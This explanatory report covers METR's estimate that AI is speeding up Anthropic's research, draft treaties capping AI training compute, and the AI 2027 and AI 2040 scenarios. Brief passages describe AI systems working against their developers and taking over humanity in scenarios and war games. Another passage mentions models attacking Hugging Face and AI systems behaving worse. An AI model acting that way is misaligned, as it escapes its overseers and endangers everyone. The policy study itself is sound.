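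The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the assumptions behind the index matter at least as much. Putting easy and hard tasks on one scale is like deciding whether going from 90 to 95 in an exam is worth more than going from 50 to 55. If the hardest tasks are further apart on the scale, recent models seem to have improved faster. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about difficulty produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

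METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The newest models also solve nearly everything in many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further progress hard to measure. METR has the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

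Benchmarks were only part of the evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

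Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

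### A new trend or a single jump

One large improvement near the end of the data can look like acceleration, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was such an improvement. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than the company's usual trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. METR, which saw Anthropic's training compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

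The unreleased models are stronger evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no other change. He thinks adding the internal models rules out that interpretation, and doing so raises the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier to about 1.9.

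A mixture of the two is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos, combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. On this reading, Anthropic's progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's main figure.

A more serious challenge comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who points out in a comment on METR's findings (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that the index for the whole industry already had a sharp bend in mid-to-late 2024. The best available models began improving about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such bend until late 2025, when one of about the same size appeared.

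Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents of that time were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same change in training, a year later. Progress in the industry's best models sped up only once, when OpenAI sped up. Anthropic's later speed-up let it catch up with OpenAI.

This could reconcile METR's result with Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If Anthropic has only recently reached the pace of improvement that the leading models have kept since 2024, its own progress has sped up without any change in the pace at the frontier.

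Conversely, total growth can speed up even when no individual company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, combined revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in 2026.

Future scores could help distinguish between the two explanations of Anthropic's speed-up. If Anthropic caught up by adopting a training method, its scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If AI is speeding up the research, and doing so more with each model, the line should keep bending upwards. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell a steeper line from a curve.

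### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic has redacted much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

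Tadepalli objects that the 80% includes a large hidden contribution from experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

The argument is based on a company's incentives. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive. They have three times as many ideas to test, so an extra chip for experiments is worth more to the company. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the company should add chips until it has as many per idea as before, which means tripling its experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress is then 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast.

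The exponents also attribute 55% of the credit to AI and 45% to compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, this splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

The claim that AI's share is under half depends on that remaining 20%. If faster researchers and extra experiment compute together explained the whole speed-up, AI's share would be 55%. The split also assumes that chips don't get more expensive as a company uses more of them, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers. But by Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of experiment compute.

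Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. The 80% could then still be correct, but only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which is hard to believe of a business that constantly decides how to use its computing power. The argument for the extra compute, however, relies on what a sensible company would do and on what staff told METR, such as one researcher's comment that only ideas and compute now limited the work. A direct figure for the growth in experiment compute would be better evidence than either.

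METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had no reason to add so many chips, so it is fair to credit AI with the progress that came from those chips. But estimating the effect of a limit on experiment compute requires Tadepalli's split. In the example above, keeping experiment compute at its old level would have cut the pace of algorithmic progress from 3 times to about 1.8 times.

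Tadepalli's account also requires a smaller uplift. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace now takes perhaps 10 times the labour, and notes that this roughly matches the Slack polls. Her estimate assumes no extra growth in compute. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, 2 to 3 times the labour would have been enough at first, which is less than the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March.

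### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at "dramatic acceleration", which roughly means AI doubling the pace of progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models.

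According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

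METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

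By the autumn, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already met it. She thinks METR's doubling, together with its view that AI is the main cause, is enough to conclude this.

Whether she is right depends partly on the baseline. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest earlier pace, while METR compares it with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR notes that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is. "May imminently meet" and "has probably just met" are both defensible descriptions of where Anthropic stood in October, because the evidence is too imprecise to choose between them.

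### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic has just made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year. If every further two years' worth doubled the pace again, the next two years' worth would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series would add up to one year.

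The calculation holds only if the pace doubles every time, and one past doubling gives little reason to expect another on schedule. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI researchers improve, each step takes longer than the last.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of how strongly research feeds back on itself, draws a more limited conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). METR's findings make him expect full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but only moderately raise his estimate of the chance of runaway progress afterwards. A modest rise in the capabilities index brought a large rise in research labour, so the first link in the feedback loop, from capabilities to labour, is stronger than he had thought. He also thinks a doubling of the pace of progress from labour alone refutes the most pessimistic views about shortages of experiment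 compute, though shortages could still appear later.

Even the first of those inferences is weaker if Tadepalli is right. A company that added experiment compute as its researchers sped up would have avoided the shortage, so its results would provide little evidence of how much progress labour can produce without more chips.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, but Tadepalli thinks the finding holds because the company can keep adding compute for experiments. Recent forecasts, however, are a reason not to dismiss the faster scenarios. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

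### Ahead of the line or past it

AI has not yet reached the threshold for a ceiling meant to stop short of full automation. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A ceiling could still keep anyone from training models that can, but the time left to impose one may be short. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from a late change of training method, governments may have more time than METR's headline figure suggests.

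If the threshold is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI development, the best models are at or just past it, and may have been since July. A ceiling based on that threshold would have to be lower than the training compute of models that companies already use every day. It could stop companies from training stronger models, but the existing ones would remain and continue to help with research.

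Such a judgement also comes late. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, after what it called unprecedented access to the company's data. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. Inspectors from a rival country would be unlikely to get better access or work faster. They could also honestly arrive at 1.1 from the same benchmark scores that led their hosts to 2.9.

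## Which treaty drafts put the limit here?

Among the main drafts of an international limit on AI training, only the agreement by Scher and colleagues uses automated AI research as the threshold to stay below. One other plan would forbid using AI to improve AI. The rest target superintelligence or dangerous AI in general, and mention AI research as one ability among several, if at all.

### An aim that the articles leave out

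Scher and colleagues published their agreement in November 2025, and it appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026. In their overview of the risks, they write that it is meant to halt progress "before the creation of AGI systems that could automate AI research". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that performs at human level in every kind of intellectual work.

The fifteen articles that governments would sign do not mention automated research. Article I forbids developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. Anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

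The agreement mentions automated AI research only in the explanatory notes that accompany its articles. One note suggests that inspectors check training data for signs that a developer is training a model to automate AI research. MIRI's own May 2026 summary of the agreement does not mention the subject.

Leaving automated research out of the articles could matter once the agreement was in force. A government that wanted a lower ceiling because a new model could do AI research would have to argue that the model was a material advance towards superintelligence. The argument is reasonable, but a government with a leading AI company to protect could dispute it. However, the omission also means that nobody has to agree on how to measure automated research. The articles rely on amounts of compute, which inspectors can check.

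### How the MIRI agreement would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each would have a veto. Other powerful states could negotiate for a seat. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and test models. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, is a special case because of its disputed status. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International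 Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The rules for a training run depend on its size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show the Technical Body all its code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts. The Technical Body can pause it later.
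- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, unless the Technical Body makes an exception for something it considers safe, such as a medical system or a self-driving car.

Further training of a finished model has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, and this limit also applies to models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to prevent anyone from greatly improving them.

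The approval rule gives each country a good deal of power over the other's companies. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's medium-sized training run for commercial reasons, and vice versa.

Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have often used numerical limits, sometimes below what countries already had. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the signatories to scrap dozens of them.

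To enforce the ceiling, each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and put it in a declared, monitored site. A large data centre could stay where it was, under its existing owner, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Countries would update their registers of chips every 90 days, and the Technical Body would track new chips from the factory onwards.

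The limit of sixteen is a compromise, because a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Under favourable assumptions (8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation), sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With slower 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^24 takes five years. Secret training up to the ceiling would therefore be possible but slow. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Sixteen is well within that difficult range, and they say the limit might have to come down to eight.

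### Who can change the numbers

A ceiling has to fall as training methods improve. The Technical Body would test models from the monitored band to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, and propose new thresholds. In an emergency its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the agreement. But the rule also makes the agreement hard to tighten, since a country that wanted the ceiling to lose its effect over time would only have to veto every reduction. Only the restrictions on research would then hold back AI progress.

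The veto also applies to surprise inspections. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could veto an inspection. China would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the agreement encourages both countries to use. The agreement authorises cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, on facilities that are building superintelligence.

The agreement would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues judged when they wrote it that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. METR's findings at Anthropic show that this judgement is now out of date. If governments signed the same text today, models that already speed up AI research considerably would stay in use, and the agreement's checks on chips are mainly meant to detect forbidden training.

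Scher and colleagues admit that governments will not sign the draft treaty soon. MIRI therefore describes a gradual route. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after that. This sequence may be realistic, but it fits badly with an argument that governments must act before somebody trains a particular kind of model.

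### The same numbers under majority rule

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An online companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares the MIRI agreement's compute thresholds, its limit of sixteen H100s and much of its wording. Its articles are also about superintelligence and never mention automated research.

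The main difference is who decides. An International Superintelligence Agency would run the treaty under a council of fifteen countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten rotating members. A majority could order an inspection or change a compute threshold, so the United States could not block an inspection of its own data centres. The agency would have 30 days to object to a medium-sized training run. If it neither replied nor asked for more time, the developer could go ahead, whereas under the MIRI agreement the developer would have to wait for two signatures.

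Majority rule would make it much easier to keep lowering the ceiling as methods improved. But the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on rules for their own AI industries. The MIRI agreement does not require this, which probably makes it easier to sign but harder to keep effective.

### The first compute cap

The 10^24 figure is older than either text. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21. Countries would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. The proposal mentions AI development as an ability only once, in a list of fields where a superintelligence might outperform people.

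This treaty is much stricter than the later ones in that it prohibits possessing and using models above the ceiling, as well as developing them. GPT-4, which came out that year, would have become illegal to run. This would remove the problem of existing models that help with AI research, but would also take away tools people use every day.

Miotti leaves the institutions vague. The treaty would come into force 60 days after a second country ratified it. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and would promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes that the United States and Britain first set their own caps, and that a multinational body called MAGIC later enforce the global one.

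### A ban on AI that improves AI

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, published by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further. Its first set of measures aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would then build stable international institutions, and after that develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. One of the plan's safety conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs".

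This is the most direct treatment of automated research in any of the plans, because it forbids the activity itself. Unlike a compute ceiling, it would also apply to existing models and to small models that are unexpectedly good at research.

It is hard to decide what the condition should cover. Taken literally, it would stop an engineer at an AI company from using a coding assistant. A narrower version would have to specify how much help from AI is allowed, and every available measure of that is easy to dispute. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader argued that the condition would add little protection and be too unpopular to put into practice. Another thought the plan's main weakness was that governments can't easily stop algorithmic progress by monitoring large data centres. A ban on AI that improves AI partly addresses the second objection, but inspectors would then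 have to police the use of models as well as their training.

### Oversight in place of a ban

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty under which a developer that crossed a compute threshold would face inspections and could continue if it passed them. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test models in several countries, would choose the threshold and examine each large model periodically during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the project.

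Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of nine dangerous abilities that includes AI development, deception, weapons acquisition and cyberattack. An institute could therefore stop a model for being too good at AI research, but the treaty would not require it to.

The advantage is that nobody has to give up larger models that turn out to be safe. But this approach depends entirely on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe the testing of AI models as immature. Testing is a particularly weak basis for a limit at automated research, because a test of that ability can take months.

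The international proposals in their review set thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, mostly lower than those in national and European law. These thresholds trigger different restrictions. PauseAI would regulate training above 10^25 FLOP, and Trager and colleagues suggest regulating it above 10^24. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory go above 10^23, and nobody above 2.5 × 10^25. That laboratory might automate AI research, so the agreement would determine who did so first but might not prevent it. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt a joint laboratory from their limit.

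Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* suggests a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. It also suggests capping the running of a model at 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. An appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, would count every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the preparation of its data. A developer could not then stay under the training cap by generating training data with another model and leaving out that model's compute.

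| Draft | Target | Number | Who decides | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, and AGI that could automate AI research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring above 10^22 | United States and China, each with a veto | A stated aim, but not in the articles |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Superintelligence | The same | Council of fifteen, by majority | Not in the articles |
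| Miotti | Human-level AI and superintelligence | Ban above 10^24, regulation above 10^21 | Yearly conference and a future agency | One example in a definition |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, for 20 years | None for this rule | International oversight system | Forbidden as an activity |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Any unacceptable risk | Oversight above a threshold still to be chosen | AI safety institutes | One dangerous ability among nine |

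### How a ceiling could rise or end

Scher and colleagues intend their limits to last until superintelligence is safe to build, but the articles contain no test for this. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over many years and a consensus that their methods work. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring might also be needed. Miotti would let the new agency lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would also do research on powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work.

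Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this question in detail. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that listed conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. They mainly explain how one country can leave. Finke then graded several possible conditions for raising a compute ceiling:

| Condition | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
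|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| The world is well enough prepared | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed period is simple, but companies could use it to prepare to race again. If the condition is based on incidents, someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could deliberately cause an incident. Good behaviour by weak models would also be poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

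Preparedness is the condition that matters most, but somebody has to judge whether it has been met. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, though they might not accept the answer if they worried about different risks or were more willing to take risks. They could instead require a specific technical result, such as a model that nobody can trick into producing harmful output, but a condition of this kind could easily be met on paper long before the danger had passed. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them beat all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days.

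Finke therefore recommends a five-year ceiling and a new organisation to work out the conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If countries could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Under this plan, a country that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, has no end date, and loosening it takes consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ceiling in place long after the danger had passed. Anyone who thinks a mistaken increase in the ceiling would be irreversible should prefer the risk of keeping it too long to the risk of losing it too soon.

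The drafts also differ on how a country can leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, and Miotti recommends six. Both the MIRI agreement and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* require twelve months, during which the country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

Finke's notice period is short because a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. But a member that left on these terms would keep all its chips and could start a forbidden training run as soon as the four months ended. The stricter terms would prevent this only if the country complied. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear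 weapons despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be far harder to pressure.

Finke expects a ceiling to rise in a series of small steps. If the ceiling is meant to stop short of automated research, the step that would allow the first model capable of that research is far more serious than the rest, because governments could not undo it. The MIRI agreement, the book's treaty and Miotti's treaty have no stricter procedure for that step than for any other increase.

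## Which forecasts and scenarios turn on automated research?

Scenario writers build plots around automated AI research, though treaty drafters mostly leave it out of their articles. In *AI 2027*, a forecast that millions of people have read, a company automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the same group, the United States and China agree to slow AI research and delay superintelligence by ten years. Neither scenario sets a ceiling on training compute below the point of automation.

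The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also uses automated research as a turning point. It bases its five scenarios on whether automated research quickly leads to general-purpose AI agents or progress levels off, and on whether a single actor dominates advanced AI.

### How AI 2027 has held up

In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, coding agents speed up a fictional company's research during 2026. The company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by September and superintelligence by the end of the year. It decides whether to keep racing a Chinese rival only after it has built the AI researcher, when evidence emerges that the system is working against it. In one ending the company keeps racing, and AI wipes out humanity. In the other it goes back to weaker models and rebuilds more carefully, but a few people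 end up with enormous power.

The forecast for 2026 has been fairly accurate. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it correctly predicted the rapid spread of coding agents early in the year. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is also close to what the scenario expected for 2026, but this comparison makes the scenario look somewhat more accurate than it was, because METR's figure includes causes other than AI.

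Kokotajlo reviewed the forecast in July, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said events were going roughly as he had expected, except that the American government was more willing to act against AI companies and AI systems were behaving worse. Nothing in the scenario's version of 2026 is as serious as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

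The most dramatic predictions are for 2027, but the group now expects those steps to come later. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, programmers are still managing coding agents in 2028, and superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing.

### What Plan A would do

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, although the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it pays. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president has five options:

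| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| C | Races, but gives up a few months of its lead for safety |
| B | Does the same while sabotaging Chinese AI |
| A | Agrees with China to slow AI research and make it public |
| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down |

The president chooses Plan A in 2029. China accepts because it has some of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

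The deal forbids rapid improvement driven by automated AI research. To enforce this, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They find existing chips by looking for large data centres and following customer records. The group estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of the chips this way and move them to licensed sites that both countries can inspect.

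New training stops for about six months while engineers refit existing data centres to run only finished models. Training then restarts at new, monitored sites. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Companies must also publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, but can keep model weights and customers' conversations private.

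Under Plan A, both countries apply the same ceiling on what AI can do, and raise it together and by the same amount. Training compute keeps growing, whereas the MIRI agreement limits FLOP. The group wants most improvement to come from larger training runs and little from new algorithms, because a government that can switch off a data centre still can't make people forget an idea. Models released to the public are meant to be bad at AI research.

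In the scenario, the two governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, once AI matches top human experts. These systems work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them. Their work makes it safe to build superintelligence in 2040. If they had failed, the pause could have continued indefinitely.

Life in the scenario changes extremely fast, although Axios' *First look* (2026) sums up the proposal as slowing everything down. The economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Most Americans live on a dividend from the AI economy.

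Plan A allows AI that matches top experts. Such AI can do AI research, so it is the kind of model that Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from training. Plan A relies on inspectors to control how people use these models, which works only if the inspectors have found nearly all the chips and the weights never leave the guarded sites.

### Why not freeze AI at a safer level?

Alexander's main reason for not simply holding AI below automated research is that agreements break down over time. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. These examples show that it is risky to count on a permanent freeze, but they differ too much to be of much help in predicting how long an AI deal would last. Plan A itself has to last from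 2029 to 2040.

Alexander also worries about the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss. By Epoch AI's estimate of all chips sold by the end of 2025, that is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. The group calculates that a secret project using one country's hidden chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Such a project would eventually overtake everyone else under a freeze, but under Plan A the open projects could advance just fast enough to stay ahead.

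Kokotajlo's reply to people who think a hidden project could succeed much sooner is that if a small cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months. That would make racing even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't help much in choosing between Plan A and a freeze. If progress depends heavily on compute, a hidden project would be slow and a freeze could last longer.

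Finally, training gets cheaper over time, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer tell who was complying. Alexander thinks that fully stopping this trend might take authoritarian measures, and would rather use the available time to solve alignment. A long freeze would also delay AI's help with other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Scher and colleagues would respond to cheaper training by restricting research, so much of the disagreement is about whether governments could do that for decades with acceptable downsides.

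### The case for shutting AI down

Plan S would stop AI development for as long as the agreement held. Kokotajlo rejects it mainly because he expects the agreement to break down and the race to resume. He says he might change his mind if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Soares expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and press ahead anyway. But Soares thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

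A shutdown would be harder to reverse if governments also dismantled the chip industry. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the equipment needed to build new factories. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive a failed agreement.

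One of the scenario's authors replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more valuable in a world where nobody else had advanced AI. The commenter said that most chips wear out after about five years and that a hidden project could not easily replace them. If that lifespan is right, dismantling the industry would greatly weaken the argument about hidden chips, though it would be extremely difficult politically.

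### The authors' own odds

The scenario's authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and supports the plan only because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous model by mistake, probably in the first few years.

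The group has also run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence that the plan would work, because the results of war games depend heavily on what the players believe and ten games is a small sample.

In one of the failures, governments tightly limited how much compute could go to AI development but could not see what developers were doing with it. Few people could work with the AI, and alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening in roughly two games. This suggests that any compute ceiling achieves little if nobody uses the extra time for work such as alignment research.

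### Who would settle disputes?

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and there is no international regulator. Everyone else can see the published research and raise objections. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main mechanism for deciding the rules.

In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Such AI would be very valuable, but it could acquire new abilities after its safety tests. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

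*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, and asks whether it amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Governments normally sign agreements to get something more predictable than a contest of strength. Under Plan A, each country would give its rival the power to cripple its economy, without knowing how they would resolve a disagreement before either used that power.

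One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even an unstructured deal was better than racing. This addresses the objection that the plan is worse than nothing, but not the objection that governments would refuse to sign it. The problem is also worse for a ceiling on capability than for one on FLOP, because governments would have to argue over whether each new model was too good at AI research.

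The essay also questions whether China would want the deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That argument works if one side knows it is losing, but neither has much reason to stop if both expect to win.

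Privacy is another concern, because the monitoring could let governments read most of what people ask AI to do. According to the essay, the plan would reserve computing power equal to only 100,000 H100s worldwide for conversations that companies must not store. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share for these conversations.

### Restrict ideas or restrict chips?

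Some critics think Plan A leaves research too free. If scientists can publish their methods, one of them may find an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres would achieve little. A commenter on the announcement wants to allow only researchers with security clearances to work with advanced ideas, and to make spreading those ideas a crime.

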